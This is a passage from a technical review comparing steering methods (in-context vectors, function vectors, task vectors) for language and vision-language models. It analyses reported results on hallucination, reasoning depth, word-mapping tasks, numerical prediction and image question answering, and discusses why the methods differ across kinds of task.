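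The same related methods worked less well for a style that takes more text to become apparent. Wang and colleagues tried to make Qwen2.5-7B explain scientific ideas in a more or less advanced way. When they used the last token, steering with the principal direction changed the rated difficulty only from 4.37 for simpler explanations to 5.35 for more advanced ones. The mean difference gave a slightly wider range, from 4.18 to 5.37. When they averaged over tokens, the mean difference gave a much wider range, from 2.85 to 8.00, but the principal direction had almost no effect, with ratings of 4.82 and 4.99.

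They attribute that failure to having too few examples for a principal direction, and note that a principal direction did better on formality, where they had 16,000 examples. They also think that last-token methods need well-matched pairs. In-context vectors combine the last token with the principal direction, so they may also work poorly when made from loosely matched texts. However, the researchers didn't test the method as originally described, with paired rewrites and a vector at every layer.

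### Invented objects in image descriptions

Vision-language models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the photograph they are describing, an error known as hallucination. In the vision-language study, Liu and colleagues steered the language part of the model with a vector made from pairs of accurate and false captions, and the part that processes images with a second vector. They call the combination Visual and Textual Intervention, or VTI. Of the two, the caption vector is more like an in-context vector.

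The models described 500 photographs. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 51.0% to 41.0% with the caption vector alone, and to 35.8% with both vectors. The caption vector also raised the share of real objects that the model mentioned from 75.2% to 78.3%, so it didn't reduce errors by making the model say less about what was there. It also made the model's attention heads draw more on the image and less on the text already written, which would plausibly reduce such errors.

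The combined method also reduced hallucination on MMHAL-Bench, which includes questions about counting, spatial relations and attributes. The rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 62% to 51%. The vectors were the same for every benchmark, so they weren't specific to one kind of question, although a search over strengths helped.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, argue that steering of this kind changes more than hallucination. They write the steering direction as

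$$d = \Delta_{\text{hall}} + \Delta_{\text{non-hall}}$$

where the first part concerns hallucination and the second concerns everything else about how the model writes. When they re-ran VTI, the average length of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions fell from 98.7 to 80.3, and Qwen-VL's fell from 82.4 to 70.1. Stronger steering produced shorter descriptions. To find out why, they fixed the text and measured, at each position, how far the score for ending the description was below the best score for continuing. Steering narrowed the gap, so the model was more likely to stop early.

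Shorter descriptions give the model fewer opportunities to make a mistake. If mistakes occur at a constant rate per word, and a share $s$ of descriptions of length $L_0$ contain at least one, then shortening them to length $L_1$ changes that share to

$$1-(1-s)^{L_1/L_0}$$

The table applies this rough calculation to both studies' figures.

| Experiment | No steering | Expected from length alone | Steered |
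|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, caption vector (Liu) | 51.0% | 47.5% | 41.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, both vectors (Liu) | 51.0% | 48.0% | 35.8% |
| InstructBLIP, caption vector (Liu) | 54.0% | 48.6% | 48.7% |
| InstructBLIP, both vectors (Liu) | 54.0% | 51.0% | 43.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VTI (Zhang) | 48.8% | 42.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen-VL, VTI (Zhang) | 38.7% | 34.1% | 31.4% |

Length could explain most of the improvement in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but it explains much less in Liu and colleagues' experiments with both vectors. The caption vector's result on InstructBLIP matches the length calculation almost exactly, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented also fell, from 18.1% to 14.2%. Shortening the text wouldn't lower that share if the model made mistakes at a constant rate, so either the vector did more than shorten the text or InstructBLIP makes mistakes more often late in a description.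 The two studies also generated text differently. Liu and colleagues used beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once, while Zhang and colleagues always took the most likely next token.

Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of length. On POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in a picture, Liu and colleagues report that VTI raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.5%. Zhang and colleagues' re-run also found gains, but their figures imply that the model became more reluctant to say yes. When the questions about missing objects named common ones, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.4%. Because half the correct answers on POPE are "yes", the error rates can be calculated from the accuracy and F1 scores. With steering, the share of missing objects that the model wrongly reported fell from about 24% to 6%, but the share of present objects that it recognised also fell, from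 90% to 78%.

Zhang and colleagues base their criticism on differences between intact and degraded images, so it doesn't automatically apply to caption pairs, where both runs use the same image. But caption pairs can also differ in unintended ways. If the GPT model usually made the false captions longer by adding details, the vector could encode brevity along with accuracy. Matching the captions in each pair for length would reduce this risk.

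The alternative method trains a small network to change the image's representation so that the model behaves as if it saw the image poorly, while preserving its other output probabilities. The principal direction of the resulting differences cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with invented objects to 31.0%, with an average length of 93.5. A direction can therefore reduce hallucination without shortening descriptions much, but this one requires training, which in-context vectors were meant to avoid.

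### Depth of reasoning

In Fractional Reasoning, Liu and colleagues use pairs of opposite instructions to control how thoroughly a model works through a problem. Answers are brief and shallow at low steering strengths and become longer and more detailed as the strength increases. At high strengths, the model can overthink and add needless complications.

Liu and colleagues generate answers at 20 steering strengths, then choose one by majority vote or with a reward model, a separate model trained to grade reasoning. The table compares steered and unsteered accuracy on competition mathematics (MATH500), school mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult science questions (GPQA), with the same number of answers in each condition.

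| Model and selection | Steering | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, vote | No | 39.2% | 86.9% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, vote | Yes | 42.6% | 89.5% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | No | 36.6% | 79.1% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Yes | 41.2% | 90.3% | 39.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, vote | No | 78.6% | 87.9% | 36.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, vote | Yes | 81.4% | 93.1% | 40.4% |
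| Qwen-2.5-7B, reward model | No | 77.2% | 91.2% | 34.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, reward model | Yes | 80.4% | 95.2% | 41.9% |

Steering improved accuracy in all 12 comparisons. This consistency is more persuasive than any single gain, especially on GPQA. Liu and colleagues used a version of GPQA with 198 questions, so Llama's improvement from 31.8% to 37.9% with voting amounts to about 12 more correct answers. They also took some baseline results from other papers, whose set-ups may have differed.

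The vector changes how much working the model writes down, but the model still relies on its existing abilities to reach the correct answers. The vector helped even DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was already trained in long reasoning. With voting, that model's accuracy rose from 87.1% to 92.7% on GSM8K and from 48.5% to 52.5% on GPQA.

The gains were smaller when the model had to review an existing solution. For this task, Liu and colleagues varied the strength of a prompt to reflect, using the weighted average of hidden states instead of contrast pairs. Average accuracy over the three benchmarks rose from 45.9% with an ordinary reflection prompt to 48.1% for Llama, and from 58.0% to 60.6% for Qwen. Too much reflection can lead a model to replace a correct solution with a wrong one.

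A preliminary method changes the steering strength during an answer. The model starts with little reflection, and the program increases the strength when a sentence appears inconsistent with the others. In one school mathematics problem, this corrected a mistake that remained with a fixed strength. The evidence is this single worked example, with no accuracy figures for a whole benchmark.

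## Results on factual and word-mapping tasks

In-context vectors improve accuracy on most simple word tasks, such as giving opposites, but results differ on whether function vectors do better. Brumley and colleagues found that function vectors did better on all four of their mapping tasks. In a later comparison on a different model, in-context vectors did better on 14 of 15 tasks. In-context vectors have done worse outside simple word tasks, with little or no gain on questions about images and larger errors in numerical prediction.

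### Four word tasks on Llama 2-Chat

In the mapping half of their comparison, Brumley and colleagues asked Llama 2-Chat 7B for antonyms, synonyms, capitalised words and capital cities. They made the in-context vectors from question-and-answer pairs and tested them with three kinds of prompt, shown here with invented examples.

| Prompt | Example for antonyms | Correct if |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Q: hot A: | The first word matches |
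| Three shuffled examples | Q: big A: dry Q: fast A: small Q: wet A: slow Q: hot A: | The first word matches |
| Natural sentence | The opposite of hot is | The right word appears anywhere |

The shuffled examples show the format and the kind of word that counts as an answer, but not the rule.

When the prompt had no examples, in-context vectors raised accuracy well above the unsteered model's, and the gain was larger than the researchers expected. Function vectors outperformed in-context vectors by a significant margin on every task with every kind of prompt.

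Both kinds of vector lost accuracy in natural sentences, even though the scoring there was more lenient. Function vectors still did considerably better than the unsteered model on all four tasks. In-context vectors kept their effect on some tasks but gave little or no improvement on others.

The result is more convincing because Brumley and colleagues tuned the in-context vectors more than the function vectors, which won on mapping tasks anyway.

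Degraded text doesn't explain the in-context vectors' lower accuracy either, at least for capitalisation, where generation entropy was 3.21 with the in-context vector and 3.23 without any vector.

### Fifteen tasks on GPT-J

In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested in-context vectors and function vectors on GPT-J. Their own method, the learnable task vector, gives every attention head a trained weight instead of selecting a few heads. They built it on function vectors, which they considered the most effective existing method, so they had no obvious reason to favour in-context vectors.

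Their 15 tasks include translation, facts about people and products, and classification. In three others, the model must identify the person, location or organisation named in a sentence. The prompt has the form "Q: hot A:", as in the other study. The table shows accuracy without examples in the prompt. The last column is the in-context vector's score minus the function vector's.

| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector | Difference |
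|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2.3% | 35.2% | 46.4% | 11.2 ± 8.1 |
| Synonym | 1.2% | 2.7% | 14.2% | 11.5 ± 4.1 |
| English to French | 0.0% | 23.4% | 40.2% | 16.8 ± 7.4 |
| English to Spanish | 0.0% | 9.0% | 16.5% | 7.5 ± 5.5 |
| Landmark to country | 0.0% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 1.8 ± 7.9 |
| Person to instrument | 0.0% | 11.3% | 17.1% | 5.8 ± 6.3 |
| Person to occupation | 0.0% | 4.3% | 17.2% | 12.9 ± 4.6 |
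| Person to sport | 0.0% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 10.2 ± 4.0 |
| Product to company | 0.0% | 29.3% | 43.0% | 13.7 ± 7.7 |
| Topic of a news story | 0.0% | 30.1% | 33.6% | 3.5 ± 8.0 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 4.8 ± 1.9 |
| Multiple-choice common sense | 10.2% | 23.0% | 28.9% | 5.9 ± 7.4 |
| Person in a sentence | 5.5% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 1.1 ± 8.5 |
| Location in a sentence | 6.6% | 37.9% | 26.4% | −11.5 ± 7.9 |
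| Organisation in a sentence | 21.9% | 48.8% | 52.5% | 3.7 ± 8.6 |

In-context vectors score higher than function vectors on every task except finding the location. Saglam and colleagues give a 95% margin of error for each score. If two independent scores have margins $m_1$ and $m_2$, the margin for their difference is about $\sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$, shown in the last column. The difference exceeds this margin on nine tasks, so in-context vectors are clearly better on eight and function vectors are clearly better at finding the location. The other six differences could be due to chance.

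The margins may be less reliable than they look. The paper describes each score as the percentage of 256 queries the model answered correctly, but no whole number of correct answers gives the in-context vector's 62.7% on landmarks, since 160 would be 62.5% and 161 would be 62.9%. The researchers must have calculated some scores differently, perhaps by averaging several runs.

In-context vectors averaged 31.1% over the 15 tasks, which is better than function vectors (24.5%) but still low. The learnable task vector averaged 41.2%. Some of the low scores are due to how answers are marked. The synonym data allow only one answer per word, so a model that gives "glad" for "happy" is marked wrong if the listed answer is "joyful".

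In-context vectors scored only 4.8% on the sentiment task, even though they did very well at sentiment transfer. The sentiment task is a mapping task, in which the model has to read a review and output the label "positive" or "negative".

### Results with shuffled examples

When Saglam and colleagues put five shuffled examples in the prompt, the advantage of in-context vectors nearly disappeared. In-context vectors scored higher than function vectors on nine tasks and lower on six. The only difference larger than its margin was on finding the person in a sentence, where in-context vectors scored 65.9% and function vectors 56.2%. In-context vectors also helped most on this task, raising the model's score from 11.7% with the shuffled examples alone.

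| Average over 15 tasks | No examples | Five shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 3.2% | 42.5% |
| Function vector | 24.5% | 53.3% |
| In-context vector | 31.1% | 55.2% |
| Learnable task vector | 41.2% | 65.6% |

Shuffled examples without a vector worked better on average than an in-context vector without examples. The clearest case is matching athletes to sports, where GPT-J scored 0% without examples and 85.5% with shuffled ones. Examples that pair athletes with the wrong sports can't teach the model who plays what, so it must have known most of the answers already. Without examples, it had no sign that the right response to "Q:" and a person's name was the name of a sport.

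An in-context vector could in principle supply that information, but it reached only 12.9% on this task. Adding it to the shuffled examples changed the score from 85.5% to 83.3%, which is within the margins of error. It helped more on antonyms, raising accuracy from 37.5% to 61.8%. Shuffled antonyms show that the answer should be a single word, but not which word, which left more for a vector to add.

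### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies differ in several ways that might have affected the ranking.

| | Brumley and colleagues | Saglam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2-Chat 7B | GPT-J 6B |
| Pairs for in-context vectors | A question with the right answer or with random words | Not stated |
| Strength of in-context vectors | Best found for each task | 0.1 for language tasks |
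| Part of the answer scored | First word | First token |
| Mapping tasks | 4 | 15 |

The choice of tasks can't fully explain the disagreement between the two studies. Both include antonyms and synonyms from Todd and colleagues' collection, and they rank the methods in opposite orders on both tasks.

Scoring the first token is more lenient than scoring the first word. If a model splits "saxophone" into "sax" and "ophone", producing "sax" is enough for a correct answer under first-token scoring. But the antonym and synonym data in the GPT-J study contain only single-token words, so the two rules should give nearly the same scores there.

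Brumley and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each task and found that in-context vectors performed worse, whereas Saglam and colleagues used a standard setting and found that they performed better. Differences in steering strength would be expected to produce the opposite pattern. Saglam and colleagues attribute the success of in-context vectors to using a different vector for each layer, but this doesn't explain why the results differ, because both studies used the method that way.

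The choice of model is a more plausible explanation, though function vectors seem to work about as well on GPT-J as on the original LLaMA 7B, a close relative of Llama 2. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) tested function vectors on the 18 simple translation, grammar, knowledge and letter-manipulation tasks that Hendel and colleagues had used. Average accuracy was 56.3% on GPT-J and 59.4% on LLaMA 7B, compared with 10.2% and 17.1% without examples or a vector. In-context vectors might still work better on GPT-J, or training as a chat assistant might change how a model responds to either method.

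It is unclear why function vectors averaged only 24.5% on GPT-J in the comparison with in-context vectors. The 15 tasks in that comparison may be harder. A faulty reimplementation is an unlikely reason, because Saglam and colleagues used the code that Todd and colleagues published.

The researchers wrote their own code for in-context vectors, and the paper doesn't specify how they laid out the pairs. On Llama 2-Chat, changing only the layout had turned no improvement in capitalisation into a large one. If the antonym pairs were plain words, the difference vector for "hot" and "cold" would point the opposite way from the one for "cold" and "hot". Such pairs have no shared direction that means "opposite", so a vector made from them would be unlikely to reach the reported 46.4%. The researchers therefore probably used texts that contained both the question and its answer, perhaps in a layout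 that worked better than using random wrong answers.

The model, the pair layout and the code remain possible causes, and neither paper has an experiment that separates them. Running both implementations on both models with the same pairs would separate them. Until then, it would be unsafe to treat either ranking as a general fact about the two methods.

Comparisons between other vectors also vary. When Ding and colleagues averaged over five models, the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues reached 75.8% and function vectors reached 48.2%. In the 15-task comparison, the two were almost equal without examples, at 26.3% and 24.5%.

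### Predicting numbers

Saglam and colleagues also tested the vectors on regression, in which a model sees several inputs with their numerical outputs and must predict the output for a new input. In the simplest version, each input $x$ is a list of 20 numbers and the output is

$$f(x) = w^\top x$$

where $w$ is a list of 20 hidden coefficients. Each prompt uses a different $w$, and the model has to infer it from the examples. In the other versions, all but a few coefficients are zero, or the function is a small neural network. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and $f(x)$.

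The models were tiny versions of GPT-2, with 9.5 million parameters and no training on text. They had learned from prompts with up to 41 examples for linear functions, or 101 for neural networks. On longer prompts, the later examples occupied positions the models had never seen in training, and their predictions became worse. The researchers added a vector to test whether it would help the models keep predicting the function accurately at those positions.

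In-context vectors made predictions slightly worse at a strength of 0.1, and still made them worse overall at 1.5, the least harmful strength found in tuning. Function vectors helped somewhat on linear functions after Saglam and colleagues increased the number of attention heads from 10 to 35, added the vector at three layers and inserted dummy examples into the prompt. The learnable task vector did much better than either method, but it had the advantage of being trained on longer prompts than the model was.

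This narrow test combines two problems, representing a particular function and working at unfamiliar positions, and a vector could fail because of the second alone. LoRA fine-tuning brought no notable improvement either, although it adjusted 196,608 parameters compared with 96 for the learnable task vector. The result gives reason to doubt that in-context vectors work on every kind of input, but it doesn't show how they would affect an ordinary language model's calculations.

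### Questions about images

In visual question answering, a model answers questions about a picture, such as "What is this?" or "How many are there?" *LIVE* (Peng, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested in-context vectors on IDEFICS-9B, an open vision-language model, using 10,000 questions from VQAv2, a general collection, and 5,046 from OK-VQA, whose questions require knowledge from outside the picture.

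| Method | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 29.25% | 30.54% |
| In-context vector | 34.75% | 30.59% |
| Function vector | 30.21% | 31.02% |
| Task vector | 43.68% | 32.68% |
| 32 examples in the prompt | 56.18% | 48.48% |
| LIVE | 58.54% | 50.08% |

The in-context vector produced about a fifth of the improvement that 32 examples did on VQAv2, and almost no improvement on OK-VQA. Function vectors did worse than in-context vectors on VQAv2 and slightly better on OK-VQA.

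Peng and colleagues counted meaningless outputs on VQAv2, such as a lone line break. With the in-context vector, the model gave 2,596 such outputs, on about a quarter of all questions, compared with 259 without a vector. Only two of the 2,596 came from yes-or-no questions.

The way they built the vector may have contributed to this. They subtracted the hidden states for a question from those for the same question with its answer. The text with the answer ends where a line break would naturally come next, so the vector could push the model to finish before it has answered. Setting the strength too high could also have been responsible. Peng and colleagues searched for the best layer for function vectors and task vectors, but they don't mention a search over strengths for in-context vectors, so better settings might have raised the scores.

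They also measured how well the vectors reproduce the effect of real examples. For each question, they recorded how 32 examples changed the representation of the first answer token, then how each vector changed it, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two changes. A good substitute for the prompt would have a similarity close to 1. The in-context vector had similarities of 0.03 on VQAv2 and −0.19 on OK-VQA, while the task vector, which comes from a prompt with examples, had 0.49 and 0.33. At least on this task, the difference between two separately processed texts is a poor estimate of the shift that a prompt produces.

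LIVE, the researchers' own method, shows that fixed vectors can work well on these tasks. Like an in-context vector, it adds one vector per layer to every token and uses the same vectors for every question. But Peng and colleagues trained the vectors, adjusting each one and its strength until the model's output resembled its output with 32 examples in the prompt, while also rewarding correct answers. LIVE performed slightly better than using the examples, and the similarity between its effect and theirs was 0.74 on VQAv2 and 0.83 on OK-VQA. But training used 8,000 questions with known answers from each collection, far more than the handful of pairs that an in-context vector needs.

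### Newer models

In-context vectors haven't been noticeably more useful for answering questions about images with newer vision-language models. Ding and colleagues tested them on Idefics2-8B, a successor to the model in the 2024 study, using two sets of questions about images and three classification tasks, one each for textures, flowers and birds. With either in-context vectors or task vectors, the model's accuracy stayed close to its accuracy without steering.

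*Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks* (2025) reports that two related methods, task vectors and function vectors, made the base version of Idefics2 less accurate at answering questions about images but better at captioning them. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 55.4% with no examples to 47.1% with a task vector and to 36.5% with a function vector. Both vectors also lowered accuracy on OK-VQA. The captions were scored with CIDEr, which measures a caption's similarity to captions that people wrote. The score rose from 40.0 without a vector to 75.2 with a function vector and to 87.6 with a task vector. Much of a high CIDEr score may come from matching the short, plain style of the human captions, which a fixed vector could plausibly teach.

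Most tests on newer text models have left out in-context vectors, but they show that the good results of function vectors on word tasks don't extend to every task with a fixed answer. Kwon and colleagues also tried function vectors on their eight text-classification benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 71.3% on Qwen-3-8B and from 58.2% to 58.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Changes on individual benchmarks were larger and went in both directions. Accuracy at identifying what a question asks for rose by 7 percentage points on Qwen-3-8B, while accuracy at judging film reviews fell by 9 points on Qwen-2.5-7B.

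Task vectors also do poorly when the examples in a prompt run in both directions, such as "hello" to "bonjour" and "bonjour" to "hello". In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, task vectors were 84% accurate when translating from English to French and 70% accurate from French to English. When the task included both directions, their accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 54% for ordinary in-context learning. The gap was wider for converting letters between lower and upper case, where ordinary in-context learning was always right with both directions mixed and the task vector was right 55% of the time.

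Methods that train on the task can match full prompts on current models. *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that learns how strongly to apply information from examples at each attention head. The table gives the method's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | No examples | Ten examples | Learned head selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.4% | 70.8% | 71.6% |
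| Country to capital | 2.4% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Capitalise first letter | 2.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| English to French | 0.7% | 83.1% | 82.0% |
| Choose the alphabetically first of five words | 18.6% | 22.4% | 92.4% |

As with matching athletes to their sports, the model could already do the first four tasks and needed the examples only to learn which task was intended. On the last task, ten examples barely helped, and the learned selection did far better than the prompt it was meant to replace.

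## Why the results differ between kinds of task

In Brumley and colleagues' comparison, in-context vectors worked better on behavioural tasks and function vectors worked better on mapping tasks. Four explanations are plausible. A fixed vector may suit a style better than a set of facts. Mapping tasks may depend on a few attention heads, which only function vectors isolate. A direction taken from whole hidden states may be too imprecise for a precise task. The results may also differ because researchers score the two kinds of task differently.

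A full explanation has to account for why the better method changes with the kind of task, not just why one kind is harder. It also has to fit the results on GPT-J, where in-context vectors did better than function vectors on most mapping tasks.

### One shift for every input

Adding the same vector to every input can make any sentence politer, but it can't select a different capital for each country. It can still help if the model already scores the right capital above the wrong ones, as in these invented next-word scores.

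| Next word | France, no vector | France, with vector | Italy, no vector | Italy, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (line break) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Paris | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Rome | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The vector adds 3 to the score of every capital, so the model names the correct capital for both countries instead of producing a line break. It chooses correctly between the capitals because it already scored the right one higher for each country. If it had scored Paris and Rome equally for France, this vector couldn't have separated them.

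Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, found something close to this in a real model. They added a vector $\theta$ to the last token of a prompt without examples and trained it to raise the probability of the right answer. For film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative", they then estimated how the vector changed the model's final hidden state $h$:

$$h_{\text{steered}} \approx h + W\theta$$

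The matrix $W$ is the same for every review. A new vector was built from it, designed only to raise the scores of both labels together. At most layers, this vector was about as accurate as the trained one. Since it favoured neither label, the choice between them must have come mainly from the model's own processing of the review.

One vector came from SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When this vector was applied to other tasks, the model scored 46% on RTE, a similar test with the same two labels, and at most 1.3% on five tasks with other answers. Guessing between two labels would give about the same score on RTE, so the vector seems to have transferred little besides the labels.

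This explains why Kwon and colleagues got a poor result when they added a fixed vector at the final layer. They compared only the scores of the permitted labels, so a model couldn't be penalized for writing a line break, and raising all the labels' scores together didn't help.

However, a fixed vector isn't necessarily weak on mapping tasks. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on capital cities, capitalisation, antonyms and four classification tasks. Average accuracy was 83.5% with a trained vector at the middle layer, 37.3% with a function vector at the same layer, and just under 80% with eight examples in the prompt. Training requires questions with known answers (240 for antonyms), but the result is still one vector added to one token. Much of the weakness of other vectors must therefore come from how researchers extract them.

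A more basic problem with the explanation is that function vectors are fixed too. Mapping tasks need a different answer for each input, which makes them hard for both methods, so this need can't explain why function vectors would be better at them.

One shift may be enough to produce a style, but several very different shifts can produce the same one. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares manually extracted style vectors with vectors predicted by a trained network. The two sets imitated authors' styles about equally well, yet they were nearly at right angles, as unrelated vectors would be. If several shifts can also produce politeness, a rough method has a good chance of finding one of them.

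### Mappings that run in both directions

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* argues for a stricter limit on what one vector can do, but its argument and experiments concern task vectors, not in-context vectors.

It proposes that a task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from all the demonstrations in the prompt. In a simplified model, one demonstration with input $\bar x$ and output $\bar y$ leads to the prediction

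$$f(x) = \bar y\,(\bar x^\top x)$$

for a new input $x$. The expression in brackets is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of $\bar y$.

Suppose this model has to turn $a$ into $A$ and also $A$ into $a$. Both outputs are multiples of $\bar y$, so $A = c\,a$ for some number $c$. Applying the task to $A$ then gives $f(A) = c\,f(a) = c^2 a$, which must equal $a$. So $c$ is either $1$, which copies the input, or $-1$, which reverses its sign.

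The results on LLaMA 7B largely follow this prediction. Task vectors were 91% accurate at turning present-tense verbs into the past tense and 96% accurate in the other direction. When both directions were mixed, their accuracy fell to 33%, compared with 52% for ordinary in-context learning. The exceptions were copying letters, at 98%, and giving antonyms, at 73%. The antonym result would fit the prediction if reversing a word's meaning is roughly like reversing the sign of a vector.

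Taken literally, however, the argument also rules out capitalising letters, which task vectors did with 91% accuracy. If every output is a multiple of $\bar y$, the model can't turn both "a" into "A" and "b" into "B". The simplified model must leave out something that real models do, most likely retrieving mappings learned in training.

The table of capitals suggests that a fixed vector can indicate what kind of answer is wanted, but works less well when the kind depends on the input. In the mixed letter-case task, the vectors led the model to the right letter but not reliably to the right case. The antonym task doesn't have this problem because "give the opposite" is the same instruction in both directions.

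In-context vectors made from plain pairs would have trouble even earlier. As with plain antonym pairs, the differences point in opposite directions, in this case for lower-to-upper and upper-to-lower pairs. The principal direction is then roughly the line between lower and upper case. Neither sign is correct, because adding the vector pushes every letter towards the same case. Question-and-answer pairs might avoid this problem.

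Using several task vectors helped only a little. On LLaMA 13B with four examples in the prompt, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% without a vector, 70.4% with one vector at the final arrow, and 72.5% with a separate vector at every arrow.

### A few attention heads

Brumley and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention heads. They measured each head's effect in the way Todd and colleagues do to select heads. They gave the model a prompt with shuffled demonstrations, replaced the head's output with its average output from proper demonstrations, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. If a model gives "cold" a probability of 5% after shuffled antonyms, and replacing one head's output raises this to 12%, the effect is 7 percentage points. They averaged each head's effect over prompts, then added up the averages for the 20 heads with the largest effects. Llama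 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so a high total means that a small fraction of them can do much to restore the task.

The total was high for naming capitals and low for detoxification. They report a strong correlation across tasks between this total and how well function vectors work, but give no coefficient. They conclude that function vectors need a small set of influential heads, and that some behaviours probably don't depend on attention alone.

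This is good evidence about when function vectors work, but some of the correlation follows from how they are made. A function vector is the sum of those same heads' outputs, so it is unlikely to achieve much if none of the heads does. The evidence also covers only six tasks, four of one kind and two of the other. The correlation doesn't explain why in-context vectors do worse on capitals, since those vectors don't use the selected heads.

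The measure may also underestimate the heads' role in behaviour, because it requires a single right answer. That suits a task like naming a country's capital, but a toxic sentence has many acceptable rewrites. If the reference rewrite begins with "I", a head that makes the model politer might raise the probability of "Perhaps" and lower that of "I", so its measured effect would be negative.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads differently, by how far their outputs on a task depart from their predicted average behaviour. This ranking needs no reference answer, so it could be a fairer test for detoxification. However, the paper compares it with the causal method on six mapping tasks and no behavioural ones.

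Brumley and colleagues' experiment with other layers shows that the selected heads carry some information about behaviour. Function vectors improved on behavioural tasks by 10.36% when added at one later middle layer and by up to 21.36% when added at two. The researchers suggest that behaviours may depend on mechanisms in the later middle layers and may need a stronger intervention. The gain from two layers fits either idea, because both the location and the number of additions change.

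Even so, the 21.36% improvement is too small to close the gap. In the detailed results, function vectors averaged 28% on the two behavioural tasks, while in-context vectors averaged 91%. If the 21.36% means percentage points, the more generous reading, function vectors would reach about 49%.

The GPT-J results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. If mapping tasks depend on a few heads, function vectors should have an advantage on them, but in-context vectors were clearly better on eight of the 15 tasks. Saglam and colleagues' learnable task vector also consists only of attention-head outputs, but it has a trained weight for every head, and it did much better than function vectors. The heads' outputs therefore contain information about the tasks, but picking a few heads and weighting them equally may lose much of it. Part of the improvement probably comes from the training itself.

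Without examples in the prompt, function vectors were clearly better only at finding locations. Yet all tasks that require finding a name in a sentence should suit them best, because attention heads move information between words.

Attention heads also influence the result after a researcher adds a vector. Yang and colleagues ranked the heads above the point where the vector was added by their influence on the answer, then switched off the top 10%. In all eight models they tested, accuracy fell far more than when they switched off a random 10%. A vector can therefore depend on attention heads for its effect without being made from their outputs. A model could rely on a few heads for a mapping task and still respond to an in-context vector.

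### Precise tasks lost among other differences

An in-context vector comes from whole hidden states, which reflect everything the model has computed about a text. Brumley and colleagues suggest that a single direction in that space is unlikely to capture the detailed mechanism of a precise task. Tone may account for much of the difference between a rude text and a polite one, but the relation between a country and its capital may account for only a small part of the difference between two answers.

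The strongest support for this explanation comes from capitalisation, where a more precise contrast between the pairs more than doubled accuracy. Todd and colleagues' results on GPT-J also fit it, because function vectors did far better than averages of whole hidden states.

But whole hidden states can encode precise tasks. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, task vectors raised LLaMA 13B's accuracy on knowledge tasks from 6.9% to 68.8% with no examples in the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that a whole-state difference between a prompt with examples and one without averaged 37.8%, almost the same as the function vector's 37.3%. They compared the two at the middle layer, which may put function vectors at a disadvantage, but the result gives no sign that isolating a few attention heads is essential. In-context vectors on GPT-J also come from whole hidden states.

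The whole-state vectors that did well in these two studies come from a prompt with examples, at the point just before the model answers, whereas an in-context vector comes from finished texts. What the researcher contrasts and where in the text may therefore matter more than whether the vector covers the whole hidden state. Peng and colleagues' measurements on questions about images also suggest this, because the task vector imitated the effect of real examples much better than the in-context vector did.

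An in-context vector changes every token at every layer, which could also cause problems. Yang and colleagues found that trained vectors could cause similar problems even when added less broadly.

| Where the trained vectors are added | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Middle layer, last token | 83.5% |
| Middle layer, last five tokens | 86.4% |
| Every fourth layer, last token | 82.4% |
| Every fourth layer, last five tokens | 51.4% |

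They attribute the drop in the last row to the capitals, capitalisation and antonyms tasks, which they think are so simple that many trained vectors overfit. An in-context vector is far less able to overfit this way. Brumley and colleagues also found that using fewer layers made in-context vectors less effective, so the number of layers alone doesn't explain their lower accuracy on mapping tasks.

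Saglam and colleagues attribute the good results of in-context vectors on GPT-J to the use of a different vector at each layer. But when Yang and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer, adding several at the last token worked no better than adding one. Using several vectors may help only when they are untrained, since a trained vector can adapt to whichever layer it is given.

### How researchers score the answers

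With in-context vectors, Llama 2-Chat produced positive text for 86.5% of negative reviews, but GPT-J named the sentiment of a review correctly only 4.8% of the time. Scoring can't be the only reason for this gap, because the models differ, but the tasks also reward very different outputs. Sentiment transfer is scored by a classifier that accepts many different positive sentences, so words such as "great", "friendly" and "recommended" all help. The naming task is scored by exact match, so the model has to produce the correct label, either "positive" or "negative".

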